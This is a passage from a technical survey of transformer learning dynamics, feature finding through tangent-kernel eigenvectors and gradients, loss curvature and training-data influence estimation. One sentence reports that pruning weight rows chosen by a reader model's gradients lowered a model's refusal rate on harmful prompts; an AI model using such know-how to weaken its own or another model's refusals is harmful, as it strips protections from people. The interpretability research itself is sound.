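| 2–10 | The query and key weights' responses to the noise take on the same sign |
| 10–40 | These responses determine the sign of the query and key weights' responses to the signal |
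| 40–2,000 | The noise token stops attending to the signal, and the remaining signs align |

The query and key responses to the noise had the same sign in 1,035 of 2,000 pairs of a neuron and a training example at the start, and in 1,967 after ten steps. Attention stayed close to uniform during the first three stages. A small gradient no longer slows a weight down, but the value weights still learn before the query and key weights because the query and key gradients have no consistent sign until the value weights have settled.

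By the end, the head attends almost entirely to the noise. The training loss falls exponentially, while the test loss stays high. This theorem assumes very strong noise, so it doesn't show that sign gradient descent generalises badly in general. In experiments on handwritten digits with added noise, plain gradient descent generalised better than both sign gradient descent and Adam. Adam went through similar stages, but with common settings the query weights' responses to the noise did not go through the final sign change.

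### How much the simplifications matter

Merging the query and key matrices changes the speed of learning. Let w = w_q w_k in the one-number head. With very small gradient steps, w changes at the rate

```
−(w_q² + w_k²) · ∂loss/∂w
```

whereas a single merged weight changes at the rate −∂loss/∂w. If w_q and w_k are both 0.1, the separate weights learn at 0.02 times the merged rate. If both are 1, they learn at twice the merged rate. Separate matrices can thus produce a slow start followed by sudden progress even where the merged analysis predicts steady learning. Bietti and colleagues argue that one step on two random factors stores the same associations as a merged matrix, which supports the end result but not the timing.

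Freezing blocks seems to matter less for what the model learns. When Bietti and colleagues trained all parameters, including the embeddings, and added normalisation and a ReLU feed-forward network, the loss curves and stored associations were similar. With four heads per layer, one first-layer head did most of the attention to the previous token while several second-layer heads shared the induction behaviour, a split that the theory doesn't predict.

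Nichani and colleagues also trained all the matrices of their two-layer model together instead of in stages, and the hidden graph appeared in the first layer's attention as predicted. But this model still had merged query-key matrices, and it stored each head's output in separate coordinates instead of adding it to the residual stream. When tokens had several parents, each head learned a different parent. Proving that this happens is still an open problem, because heads that start out identical must first become different.

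Orthogonal embeddings are harder to justify for language models. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens and only 768 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be orthogonal, and related words should have similar vectors anyway. Bietti and colleagues found that associations formed more slowly in lower dimensions, even with random vectors.

### Training all layers together

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analyse attention-only models in which several layers and heads train at the same time. They argue from symmetry that if relabelling the tokens doesn't change how likely the training data are, it can't change the expected gradient either. In the simplest case, a matrix with one row and one column per token can then have only two values, one on the diagonal and one everywhere else. They add a similar argument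 for positions, so 28 numbers describe the query-key and final output matrices of a two-layer model with one head per layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses permutation symmetry in the same way for a two-layer model that learns to search graphs.

Only four of the 28 numbers grow substantially during training. Three form an induction head, and the fourth stores memorised pairs of tokens. The model learns the memorised pairs first, which removes most of the errors that would otherwise train the induction head. Its gradient is then multiplied by approximately

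```
f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v
```

where f_r is the share of queries with rare tokens and f_v the share of the remaining queries in which a token has an unusual partner. If both are 10%, the induction head receives 19% of its original gradient. Repeating the relevant pair b times in a long context multiplies the gradient by about b.

Musat and colleagues prove that weights which start in this 28-dimensional space stay there. Random initial weights start outside it, and the evidence that training moves them towards it is experimental. When they trained only along the four main directions, learning looked much the same as in unrestricted training. The theory assumes merged query-key matrices, fixed value matrices and orthogonal embeddings. It also relies on an exact symmetry that real language lacks, since swapping two words usually changes how likely a text is.

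Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, do without this symmetry and analyse natural text. They keep merged query-key matrices and give every word its own coordinate, but train all layers at once from very small weights. After s steps with learning rate η, the largest terms in the weights grow approximately as

```
output matrix:        sη
value matrices:       (sη)² / 2
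query-key matrices:   (sη)⁴ / 8
```

each multiplied by a fixed matrix of word statistics. For the output matrix, these statistics are how often each word follows another. The value matrices combine them with how often words occur in the same context, such as "pond" before "fish". At sη = 0.02, the three factors are 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.00000002. Output weights therefore learn before query-key weights even when no one freezes blocks or trains them in stages.

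Im and colleagues tested the predicted matrices on a three-layer model trained on TinyStories with a 3,000-word vocabulary. At a learning rate of 0.005, the theorem covers only the first five steps, but the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights stayed at or above 0.998 for all 100 epochs. At a learning rate of 0.05, where the theorem doesn't cover even one step, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for random guessing, to 5.35. Cosine similarity ignores size, so these figures confirm the predicted direction of the weights but not their predicted growth rates.

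The test closest to ordinary training used checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, which has feed-forward layers and many heads. Its weights can't be compared directly with the predicted matrices, so Im and colleagues compared correlations between tokens. The model's correlations agreed strongly with the predicted ones early in training, except for attention in the first layer. The agreement then weakened, starting in the earlier layers. The researchers also examined individual heads in three layers and found that heads specialised fastest in the middle one. The theory doesn't explain how heads specialise, because all layers start with the same predicted matrices.

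## Finding learned features in Jacobians and gradients

Bietti and colleagues could look for specific associations in the weights because they knew which ones an induction head needs. For most trained models, nobody knows which associations to look for, so researchers have tried to find features in the weight derivatives. A feature here is a property of the input that the model has learned to detect, such as whether a text is in the past tense. One approach compares the parameter Jacobians of many inputs, and another decomposes the gradient from a single prompt.

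### Why a kernel eigenvector can be a feature

For a network with one output and N inputs, the empirical neural tangent kernel K is an N-by-N matrix. Each of its eigenvectors has one entry per input. A feature also assigns a number to each input, for example 1 if a text is in the past tense and 0 if it isn't. Lin conjectured that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues match features the network has learned.

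Each eigenvector ψ also has a direction in weight space, Jᵀψ. Moving the weights along it changes the output at each input in proportion to that input's entry in ψ, because J Jᵀψ = Kψ = λψ. The one-number head, with w_o fixed and the sequences A = 1, 3 and B = 3, 3, has two eigenvectors:

| Eigenvalue | Entry for A | Entry for B | Weight direction (w_q, w_k, w_v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.6 | 0.703 | 0.711 | (0.381, 0.191, 4.176) |
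| 0.19 | 0.711 | −0.703 | (0.385, 0.193, −0.044) |

The eigenvector with the large eigenvalue gives A and B almost the same number. It points mostly along the value weight, which raises both outputs. The other eigenvector distinguishes the two sequences through the query and key weights, which affect only A. A large eigenvalue therefore doesn't guarantee an informative feature.

An eigenvector ψ can also be used to score inputs outside the dataset. The score of a new input x is the sum of ψ_i K(x_i, x) over the dataset's inputs x_i, where ψ_i is the entry of ψ for x_i.

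When a model has several outputs, Lin either analyses them one at a time or stacks them all into one large matrix. The kernel can also include just one layer's weights. For a language model, Lin approximates the leading eigenvectors with Lanczos iteration, using the products J(Jᵀv) described earlier. Even v is too large to handle easily in Gemma-3-270M, a small Google language model with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, where it would have 268 million entries for 1,024 inputs. But the model computes all its logits by applying the unembedding matrix to a final stream vector of only 640 numbers. Lin therefore differentiates that vector and corrects for the unembedding matrix, which shrinks v to 655,360 entries without changing the resulting eigenvectors.

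### Addition modulo 29

The first test used a task whose solution researchers already understood. A network receives two integers a and b from 0 to 28 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 29. It has one hidden layer of 512 neurons, which square their inputs, and trains on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. It shows grokking, learning to generalise to the other pairs mostly between epochs 75 and 100. The trained network represents a and b as waves such as cos(2πka/29), with 14 frequencies k, and combines them into waves in a + b and a − b. Each frequency has a sine and a cosine, so there are 28 functions for each of a, b, a + b and a − b.

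The kernel's eigenvalues drop sharply after one group of 56 eigenvectors and again after another 56, so each group is the size of two 28-vector families. Lin compared each group with a family by adding up the squared inner products between them, so a score of 28 means the group contains the whole family. The leading group scored 27.54 with the waves in a, and the next group scored 26.53 with the waves in a + b, while random vectors scored about 1.8. The leading group also contained the waves in b, and the next group also contained the waves in a − b.

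These scores are weaker evidence for waves than they seem. Since a has 29 possible values, every function of a that averages to zero is a weighted sum of the 28 waves in a. The score of 27.54 shows that the eigenvectors can express functions of a alone, and it would be just as high if the network had represented a differently. Likewise, every such function of the correct answer is a weighted sum of the waves in a + b, and the outputs of any successful network depend on the correct answer. The waves in a − b are more informative, because the task doesn't require the difference, but the known solution produces it as a by-product.

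Lin also found that the leading group matches the waves in a and b before any training. The first layer's kernel contains the inner product of the two inputs. Each input marks a and b with a 1 in separate lists of 29 positions, so the inner product is 2 for identical pairs, 1 for pairs that share only a or only b, and 0 otherwise. The random initial weights have the same distribution for every number, so shifting every a by the same amount leaves the kernel roughly unchanged. A matrix with this symmetry has waves as eigenvectors.

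The size of the leading group can also be derived. Averaged over random weights, the first layer's kernel is proportional to the square of the inner product of two inputs, which is 4, 1 or 0. The matrix of these squares has eigenvalue 60 for the constant function, 31 for 56 functions of a alone or b alone, and 2 for the remaining 784. The leading group therefore reflects how the dataset encodes its inputs. Learning shows up in the next group, whose overlap with the waves in a + b started small and rose fastest around the start of grokking.

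### A transformer with few frequencies

A one-layer transformer on the same task provides a stricter test, because it uses only a few frequencies, which differ from run to run. In the main run it used two, so each family had four functions instead of 28. Lin computed a separate kernel for each weight block. For the unembedding weights, the top five eigenvectors scored 3.97 out of 4 against the waves in a + b. For the attention head's value and output weights and both feed-forward matrices, the top five scored between 3.86 and 3.90 against sums of a wave in a and the same wave in b. Random vectors never scored above 0.16. The fifth eigenvector is probably a constant.

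Lin repeated the experiment with four other random seeds and stopped each run after 4,000 epochs:

| Frequencies used | Test accuracy | Overlap with waves in a + b, unembedding weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 3.94 of 4 |
| 4 | 96.9% | 6.41 of 8 |
| 3 | 91.9% | 4.26 of 6 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 4.36 of 8 |

The overlap is higher in the runs that learned the task better, as one would expect if the eigenvectors follow the learned solution.

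For the unembedding weights, however, the kernel adds nothing to an analysis of activations. The derivative of a logit with respect to its unembedding weights is the final stream vector, so the kernel for one output is the inner product of two such vectors. Its eigenvectors are the principal components of the activations, computed without subtracting the mean. In this one-layer model, the same holds for the feed-forward output weights and the neurons' activations. In deeper models, the kernel has another factor that measures how strongly later layers respond to a change, and this factor could reveal something that activations alone don't show.

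### Grammar in a small language model

Nobody knows the full solution that Gemma-3-270M has learned, so Lin compared its eigenvectors with grammatical labels. The dataset has 1,024 excerpts of 64 tokens from TinyStories, 128 for each of eight parts of speech. The true next word and the model's predicted next word both have that part of speech. A tagging program supplied six other labels for the predicted word, such as plural and past tense. For each of the 18 layers, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors for the feed-forward output weights and, as a baseline, the top 25 principal components of the residual stream.

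For each label, Lin picked the best match on half of the excerpts and tested it on the other half. The score is the probability that a random excerpt with the label gets a higher number than a random excerpt without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Some of the results:

| Label of the next word | Best eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Determiner ("the", "my") | 0.758 | 0.717 |
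| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Infinitive | 0.9995 | 0.983 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The eigenvectors did better on 13 of the 14 labels, with an average gain of 0.034 over all 14. On three new samples of excerpts, they did better on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13 labels, so the advantage is small but fairly consistent. Some eigenvectors are also easy to interpret without labels. For one in layer 16, the 20 highest-scoring excerpts all end just before a verb in its base form, after words such as "started to" or "couldn't".

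The comparison doesn't show that derivatives caused the gain. The kernel for the feed-forward output weights is built partly from the neurons' activations, while the baseline used the residual stream. Principal components of the neurons' activations would be a fairer baseline. The labels also describe the word the model is about to predict, so an eigenvector may match a label because it groups excerpts with similar predictions. Features a model uses halfway through a computation would be a harder test.

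Lin acknowledges that the model and dataset are small and the stories unusually simple. The networks are not in the lazy regime, so no theorem predicts that their eigenvectors will match features. All the results are correlations, since Lin did not intervene on a model to see whether its behaviour changed.

### Translating a single gradient into words

The gradient from one prompt is easier to inspect because it is a sum of one outer product per token. Katz and colleagues translate the vectors in these products into words using the logit lens. The lens applies the model's final normalisation to a vector, multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. For each feed-forward matrix, only one of the two vectors in each product has the width of the residual stream, so they translate that one. For W_1 it is the token vector x, and for W_2 it is the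 backward signal u, the derivative of the loss with respect to the feed-forward output.

A gradient step changes an active neuron's input weights by adding or subtracting a scaled copy of the input x. Katz and colleagues call this the "imprint". If the neuron's output lowers the loss, the step adds x, so the neuron will respond more strongly to similar inputs.

The step also subtracts a multiple of u from the neuron's output weights, which Katz and colleagues call the "shift". At the top of the network, u is a weighted sum of unembedding vectors, and only the target token's weight is negative. Subtracting u therefore moves the neuron's output towards the target. Skip connections carry the same vector back to earlier layers. Because the target's weight is negative, the target should appear at the bottom of the logit lens's ranking, so for W_2 they look at the lowest-ranked tokens.

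In one study, researchers computed gradients for 100 prompts in GPT-2 and Llama 2, each with a new fact as the target. For "Obama grew up in" with the target "Paris", the lowest-ranked token was "Paris" in most layers of GPT-2 small, and related words such as "Macron" also appeared. In GPT-2 XL, most backward signals were close to zero. The large ones were at the subject's tokens in the first layers and at the last token around the second quarter of the layers.

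The loss puts "Paris" into the gradient, so finding it there reveals little about what the model already knows, but it does show that the backward signal stays readable through many layers. The positions of the large updates are more informative, and so are the vectors x, which come from the model's processing of the prompt. For the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", one of these vectors translates to "team".

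The logit lens works less well in early layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) attributes this to the residual stream having no fixed basis, so that an early layer can represent a concept in a different direction from the output layer. The Jacobian lens gives each token a vector at every layer by passing the token's unembedding vector back through an average input Jacobian. Apart from the final normalisation, a backward signal is a weighted sum of unembedding vectors passed back through the prompt's own Jacobian. Comparing backward signals with the Jacobian lens's vectors, instead of the unembedding vectors, might therefore correct for the difference in direction. This may not help in roughly the first third of the model, where *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the lens's output as noisy and mostly uninterpretable.

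The output layer also limits how much a backward signal can contain, because the unembedding matrix compresses the derivative with respect to the logits into a vector with far fewer entries. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) found that 95–99% of the gradient's norm lies in directions that this step removes, across five model families. Since the squares of perpendicular lengths add up, the surviving part still has 14–31% of the original length. In Llama-3.1-70B, the entry for the correct token kept its sign, but much of what survived was noise spread over the many small entries. When a backward signal is translated into a long list of tokens, the correct token is therefore the most reliable part, and the rest deserves little trust.

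Katz and colleagues also tested the shift by imitating it without a backward pass. They ran a prompt through GPT-2 XL, chose one feed-forward layer, and added an outer product of the neurons' activations and the target's unembedding vector to its output weights. On 1,000 facts, this changed the answer to the edited prompt about as often as leading editing methods did. It worked less well than ROME, one of those methods, on paraphrases and at leaving other facts alone. The experiment confirms that such a shift can change an answer. But adding the vector for "Paris" to a layer's output would favour "Paris" regardless of where the model had stored the original fact. Katz and colleagues caution that such tests can confuse editing knowledge with shifting outputs.

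### The backward pass of attention as a map

Feed-forward gradients show what a training step would write, and attention gradients show where it would make a head look. In *Reversed Attention*, Katz and Wolf arrange the derivatives of the loss with respect to a head's attention scores, divided by √d_k, in a matrix R. Like the attention matrix, R has one row per attending token and one column per attended token. It also has a similar role in the backward pass:

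```
gradient for query i:   Σ_j R_ij k_j
gradient for key j:     Σ_i R_ij q_i
```

For the one-number head with a causal mask and a target of 2, the score gradients from the earlier example form the second row of R:

```
attention                reversed attention
| 1       0     |        |  0        0     |
| 0.047   0.953 |        | −0.082    0.082 |
```

A negative entry means that gradient descent will raise that score. Each entry has the token's current attention weight as a factor, so a token that receives almost no attention gets an entry near zero, even if attending to it would greatly reduce the loss.

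Katz and Wolf gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of", with the target "Florence". Of the model's 1,200 heads, the one with the largest reversed attention had entries that would increase attention to "Italy" and reduce attention to "France". In GPT-2 small, a head attended mostly to the first token of "Cherry tomato is a type of", but with "tomato" as the target, its reversed attention was concentrated on the link from "of" to "tomato".

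To test whether large entries identify important heads, Katz and Wolf switched off all heads and restored them in order of the size of their reversed attention. They compared this with causal mediation, which ranks heads by replacing each head's output in turn and measuring the effect. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of heads restored. These are averages for GPT-2 XL over six tasks, such as naming a country's capital, with one or five worked examples in the prompt:

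| Ranking | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed attention | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Causal mediation | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Random order | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Size of ordinary attention | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With five examples, reversed attention did better than causal mediation on all six tasks. With one example, when the model often failed the task, causal mediation did better on four of the six. Reversed attention takes only one forward and one backward pass per prompt, and its ranking also uses the correct answer, which ordinary attention doesn't contain.

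Katz and Wolf then averaged the reversed attention of training prompts and added a scaled copy to each head's attention on new prompts, without changing any weights. With no worked examples in the prompt, accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | GPT-2 XL | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word | 0.00 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.78 |
| Choose the middle of three words | 0.46 → 1.00 | 0.11 → 1.00 |
| Name the next item in a series | 0.03 → 0.16 | 0.09 → 0.53 |
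| Give the opposite of a word | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.02 → 0.24 |

Adding averaged ordinary attention gave much lower accuracy on all four tasks, so the content of the map matters. The method needs prompts of the same length and format. The improvement was largest on the two tasks where the relevant word is always in the same place, since an average map can store that position but not the opposite of every word.

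### Later methods

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) presents its method as a complement to Backward Lens. The method analyses the singular vectors of the unembedding matrix and needs no prompts or gradients, so it describes the model's vocabulary in general rather than the effect of training on a particular fact.

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a language model to describe a complete weight update. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B on individual facts or behaviours, added each resulting update to the weights of a "reader" model, and trained the reader to describe what had changed. Given 100 attempts per unseen update, the reader produced at least one correct description for 2% of facts and 16% of behaviours. This is far from usable, but the reader did assign the correct description a higher probability with the matching update than with another update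 of the same type.

The reader's gradients were more useful than its descriptions. Chen and colleagues used the gradients to choose which 0.5% of weight rows to remove from the original model. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 57.9% to 64.1% when they aimed to increase refusals, and fell to 55.4% when they aimed to reduce them.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, combine gradients from many prompts, as Lin does, but use them to find important attention heads. For each of 12 tasks, they take 100 prompts with five paraphrases each and average the loss gradients over each prompt's paraphrases. For each layer, they then compute one matrix of inner products between these averaged gradients for the attention weights and another for the feed-forward weights. Without the averaging, each entry would be g_iᵀ K(x_i, x_j) g_j, where K is the tangent kernel and g_i is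 the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs for prompt x_i. They use each matrix's eigenvectors to find the weight directions that the prompts share, and rank a head highly if it accounts for a large part of those directions.

In GPT-2 small, they tested the ranking by replacing the top heads' activations with activations from altered prompts. The ranking did about as well as attribution methods that need altered prompts to find the heads. On sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", its top ten heads all belonged to a 26-head circuit that earlier researchers had identified. Ranking heads by the size of their gradients was only slightly better than chance, so the directions that the gradients share contain information that their size does not.

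### Testing whether a model uses a feature

Lin's eigenvectors still need to be tested by intervention, but the most obvious test, changing the weights along Jᵀψ, would be weak evidence that the model uses a feature. If the eigenvector ψ matches past tense, this change will affect the outputs most on past-tense excerpts even if the model never uses that feature, because the effect follows, to first order, from the definition of an eigenvector.

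A better experiment would remove the corresponding direction from the neurons' activations and run the model on new text. The result would show that the model depends on that direction if its past-tense predictions got worse, its other predictions stayed the same, and removing a random direction or a principal component of similar size did not have this effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports such interventions for the Jacobian lens, including one that swaps an activation's components along two tokens' lens vectors and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

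Zhang and colleagues come closest to such a test for weight gradients. They restricted the residual stream to directions derived from a few heads that their method had linked only to the Mary-and-John task. The model's preference for the correct name rose by 0.67 logits, while its preference for the correct answer fell on all 11 other tasks. This supports a specific role for those directions. It shows that they help with the task, but not that they are necessary for it.

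Reversed attention needs a different experiment because it shows which attention would help produce a chosen target, and the model may not have used that attention for its original answer. In the tomato example, one could block attention from "of" to "tomato" in that head and measure whether the probability of "tomato" falls. The equivalent for Backward Lens is to remove the feed-forward outputs at the positions with the largest updates and check whether the model stops producing the original fact.

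## From Jacobians to curvature, memorisation and training-data influence

The weight directions Lin derived from the tangent kernel also describe the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the loss gradient changes with the weights. Researchers use curvature to estimate which training documents an output depends on, and to find the weights a model uses to reproduce memorised text.

### Splitting the Hessian

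Let J be the parameter Jacobian and u the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, so that the loss gradient is Jᵀu. A change in the weights changes both u and J, so differentiating again gives two terms:

```
Hessian = Jᵀ S J + Σ_k u_k ∇²f_k
```

Here S is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, and ∇²f_k is the second derivative of output k with respect to the weights. The first term, the Gauss-Newton matrix, uses only first derivatives of the network and has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. The second term can have eigenvalues of either sign.

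Take the one-number head at the second token of 1, 3, with a target of 2 and half the squared error as the loss. The diagonal entries of the Hessian are:

| Weight | Gauss-Newton | Second term | Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_q | 0.294 | −2.665 | −2.371 |
| w_k | 0.073 | −0.666 | −0.593 |
| w_v | 8.440 | 0 | 8.440 |

The output is linear in w_v, so the second term is zero for that weight. For w_q, the second term is negative and nine times as large as the Gauss-Newton entry, so the loss curves downwards even though the Gauss-Newton matrix alone implies upward curvature.

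If the target were 2.905, the error u would be zero and the two matrices would agree. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) lists small errors as one condition for a good match and the lazy regime as another. A language model's errors never reach zero, because nobody can fully predict the next word. The second term can still be small on average, because a well-calibrated model's errors cancel over texts that share the same context.

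### The same eigenvalues as the tangent kernel

For half the squared error, S is the identity and the Gauss-Newton matrix is JᵀJ, while the tangent kernel is JJᵀ. Suppose ψ is an eigenvector of the kernel with eigenvalue λ. Then

```
JᵀJ (Jᵀψ) = Jᵀ (JJᵀψ) = λ (Jᵀψ)
```

so Jᵀψ is an eigenvector of the Gauss-Newton matrix with the same eigenvalue. It can't be the zero vector unless λ is zero, because its squared length is ψᵀJJᵀψ = λ|ψ|². Multiplying an eigenvector of JᵀJ by J proves the converse. The two matrices therefore have the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to a factor of 1/N if the loss is an average over N inputs.

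For the sequences 1, 3 and 3, 3, the kernel had eigenvalues of 17.6 and 0.19. The Gauss-Newton matrix for w_q, w_k and w_v has the same two eigenvalues and a third equal to zero, for the direction that leaves w_q w_k unchanged to first order. With a squared loss, the kernel's leading eigenvectors thus correspond to the most sharply curved directions in weight space. For other losses, the kernel must also include S.

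### The Fisher matrix and K-FAC

The Fisher matrix measures how sensitive a model's predicted probabilities are to its weights. To compute it, one draws a token y from the model's own predictions, takes the gradient of the log-probability of y, and averages the outer product of this gradient with itself over many draws and inputs.

With logits as outputs, the gradient is Jᵀ(e_y − p). Averaging the outer product of e_y − p with itself over tokens y sampled from p gives diag(p) − ppᵀ, the softmax derivative again. This is also the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits, so the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are the same for a language model. Using the actual next tokens from the training text instead of sampled ones generally gives a different matrix.

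Even one weight matrix has a Fisher block too large to store. For a matrix of 4,096 by 16,384, the block has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, makes it manageable. Flattened, the gradient from one token is x ⊗ g, with x the incoming activation and g the backward signal. K-FAC replaces the average of a product with a product of averages:

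```
average of (x xᵀ ⊗ g gᵀ)  ≈  (average of x xᵀ) ⊗ (average of g gᵀ)
```

The two factors together have 285 million entries. Each eigenvector of their Kronecker product is an outer product of one eigenvector from each factor, and its eigenvalue is the product of the two corresponding eigenvalues.

K-FAC's approximation is exact if the activation x and the backward signal g are independent, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose x = 2 and g = 0 half the time, and x = 0 and g = 2 the other half. The averages of x² and g² are both 2, so K-FAC gives a curvature of 4, but the true value, the average of x²g², is 0. EK-FAC refines the method by keeping K-FAC's eigenvectors and measuring the curvature along each one directly. Both methods ignore interactions between different weight matrices.

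### The curvature of a transformer layer

For a single attention layer with a squared loss, Ormaniec and colleagues worked out both terms of the Hessian in closed form. The blocks depend on different moments of the attention distribution, and therefore on different powers of the token size:

| Block | Gauss-Newton: moments | Power | Second term: moments | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value–value | mean | 2 | none (the term is zero) | – |
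| Value–query | mean, covariance | 4 | covariance | 3 |
| Query–query | covariance | 6 | third moment | 5 |
| Query–key | covariance | 6 | third moment, covariance | 5 and 3 |

The powers for the second term leave out the error u, which also depends on the tokens. The third central moment measures how lopsided the tokens' spread around their mean is. In the one-number head it is −0.327, which is negative because the little attention that doesn't go to the token 3 goes to a token far below the mean. Multiplying it by the squared derivative of the score's coefficient (9) and by the error (0.905) gives the −2.665 in the first table.

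Ormaniec and colleagues checked these powers on one GPT-2 block trained with cross-entropy loss to add digits. As they scaled the token vectors, the value block grew with the second power of the scale, as predicted. The whole query block grew with the fifth power predicted for the second term, rather than the sixth power predicted for the Gauss-Newton term. They suggest that other factors suppress the Gauss-Newton term. Token entries are also usually below 1 at the start of training, which makes their fifth power larger than their sixth.

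In the same kind of model, the entries of the query block were about 100 times smaller than those of the value block. With the softmax removed and the raw scores used as attention, the two blocks had entries of similar size. This follows from the formulas, since without the softmax every Gauss-Newton block depends on the sixth power of the token size. Removing the softmax also eliminates the second term from all the diagonal blocks, because the output is then linear in each weight matrix separately. Without that term, the negative curvature for w_q in the example could not occur.

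The dependence on the input grows rapidly with the number of attention layers. In a stack of D attention layers without softmax or normalisation, each layer uses its input three times, so the Jacobian contains 3^D copies of the token matrix. With three layers, doubling every entry of the token matrix multiplies the Gauss-Newton matrix by 2⁵⁴, compared with 4 in a linear feed-forward network of any depth. Normalising the input to attention brought the growth rates of the query and value blocks much closer together, which supports the view that transformers need normalisation more than simpler networks do.

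Petrov and colleagues extended the formulas to a full block with layer normalisation and a ReLU feed-forward network. ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the origin, so it adds no curvature of its own. Layer normalisation has a nonzero second derivative, and in their post-norm design it comes last. The block's output is therefore no longer linear in W_2 or W_V, so the second term is generally nonzero for these weights too.

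They also bound the size of the Hessian and use the bound to argue that the loss surface settles as the dataset grows, with the change from each new example shrinking like 1/k after k examples. The Hessian bound supplies the constant, but the 1/k rate isn't specific to transformers, because adding one number to an average of k numbers always has an effect of that order. Their proof also assumes that the same weights are a minimum before and after the new example is added, which is possible only if the new example's gradient is zero at those weights.

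### Estimating the influence of a training document

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one document had been missing from its training data. Suppose the weights minimise the average loss over N documents. Without document m, the gradient at these weights is no longer zero but −∇L_m/N. If the loss is roughly quadratic with Hessian H, the new minimum lies where H times the weight change cancels this gradient:

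```
change in weights             ≈  (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L_m
change in loss on a query q   ≈  (1/N) ∇L_qᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_m
```

If H were the identity, the second line would be an inner product of two loss gradients, the same quantity that predicts the effect of a gradient step. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to flat directions, where a small gradient from one document can move the minimum far.

A model with a single weight shows how good the approximation is. Suppose the weight is fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by minimising half the squared error. The minimum is their mean, 3, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 6 lowers the weight by 1, but it actually falls by 1.5, to the mean of 1 and 2. The formula is off because it still uses the curvature of all three examples after one has been removed. With a thousand copies of each number and only one 6 removed, the error is about 0.03%.

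For a neural network, H usually has no inverse because of its null directions, and it may have negative eigenvalues if training stopped early. The standard remedy is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix and damp it by adding a constant λ to its diagonal. Damping mostly reduces influence along flat directions. With λ = 0.1, the inverse along a direction of curvature 10 barely changes, from 0.1 to 0.099, while along a direction of curvature 0.01 it falls from 100 to 9.1.

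Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that these changes alter what the practical formula predicts. In their account, it comes closer to predicting the effect of continuing from the trained weights, pushing the model to do worse on the document while penalising changes to the weights and to the other predictions. It does not predict the result of retraining from scratch.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to language models of up to about 50 billion weights, using EK-FAC. They inspected the highest-ranked documents and found that the scores depended heavily on surface features of the text, although the connections were more abstract in larger models. They could not check the estimates directly because retraining models of that size without particular documents was far too expensive. Most newer work checks its estimates this way on smaller models.

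### Comparing influence estimates with retraining

Hong and colleagues trained small networks on images of digits about 5,000 times per setting, each time leaving out a random half of the data, and measured how well influence scores predicted the results. The predictions generally became less accurate with each simplification of the curvature, from the full Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix, then to separate blocks for each layer, EK-FAC and finally K-FAC. The last step usually added the largest share of the curvature error, because K-FAC gets the eigenvalues wrong.

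When training stopped after 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused only 4% of the error in the curvature but 72% of the lost accuracy in the influence scores. After 1,000 epochs, its share of the lost accuracy was 5%. The second term of the Hessian therefore matters for influence scores when a model is far from convergence, at least in networks this small.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the inverse Hessian. They give every training example a weight in the loss and differentiate the final model's output with respect to these example weights, working backwards through every training step. The method doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, and it needs no damping. To test it, they removed random sets of 1% of the training examples, retrained with the same initial weights and data order, and compared predicted with actual losses. The rank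 correlation was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, while EK-FAC and another approximate method, TRAK, did no better than chance. For an image model it was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best approximate method.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the approximate methods, because they estimate an average over random initial weights and data orders, whereas MAGIC predicts one particular training run. But it shows that a linear approximation in the example weights is accurate when only 1% of the data is missing, although MAGIC's accuracy declined as the missing share rose to 20%. The usual estimates must therefore be weak mostly because of their other assumptions. For every output explained, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. It also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects. It is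 therefore impractical for pretraining a large model.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why methods that use less compute fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents taught each fact. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first in about 70% of cases. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of the documents in its top 50 were right. This low recall doesn't by itself mean that influence functions fail at their original purpose of estimating how removing a document would change the model, because removing one of 50 documents that teach the same fact should change it very little.

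They traced much of the problem to the cross-entropy loss. If the model gives the correct token probability p, the gradient is

```
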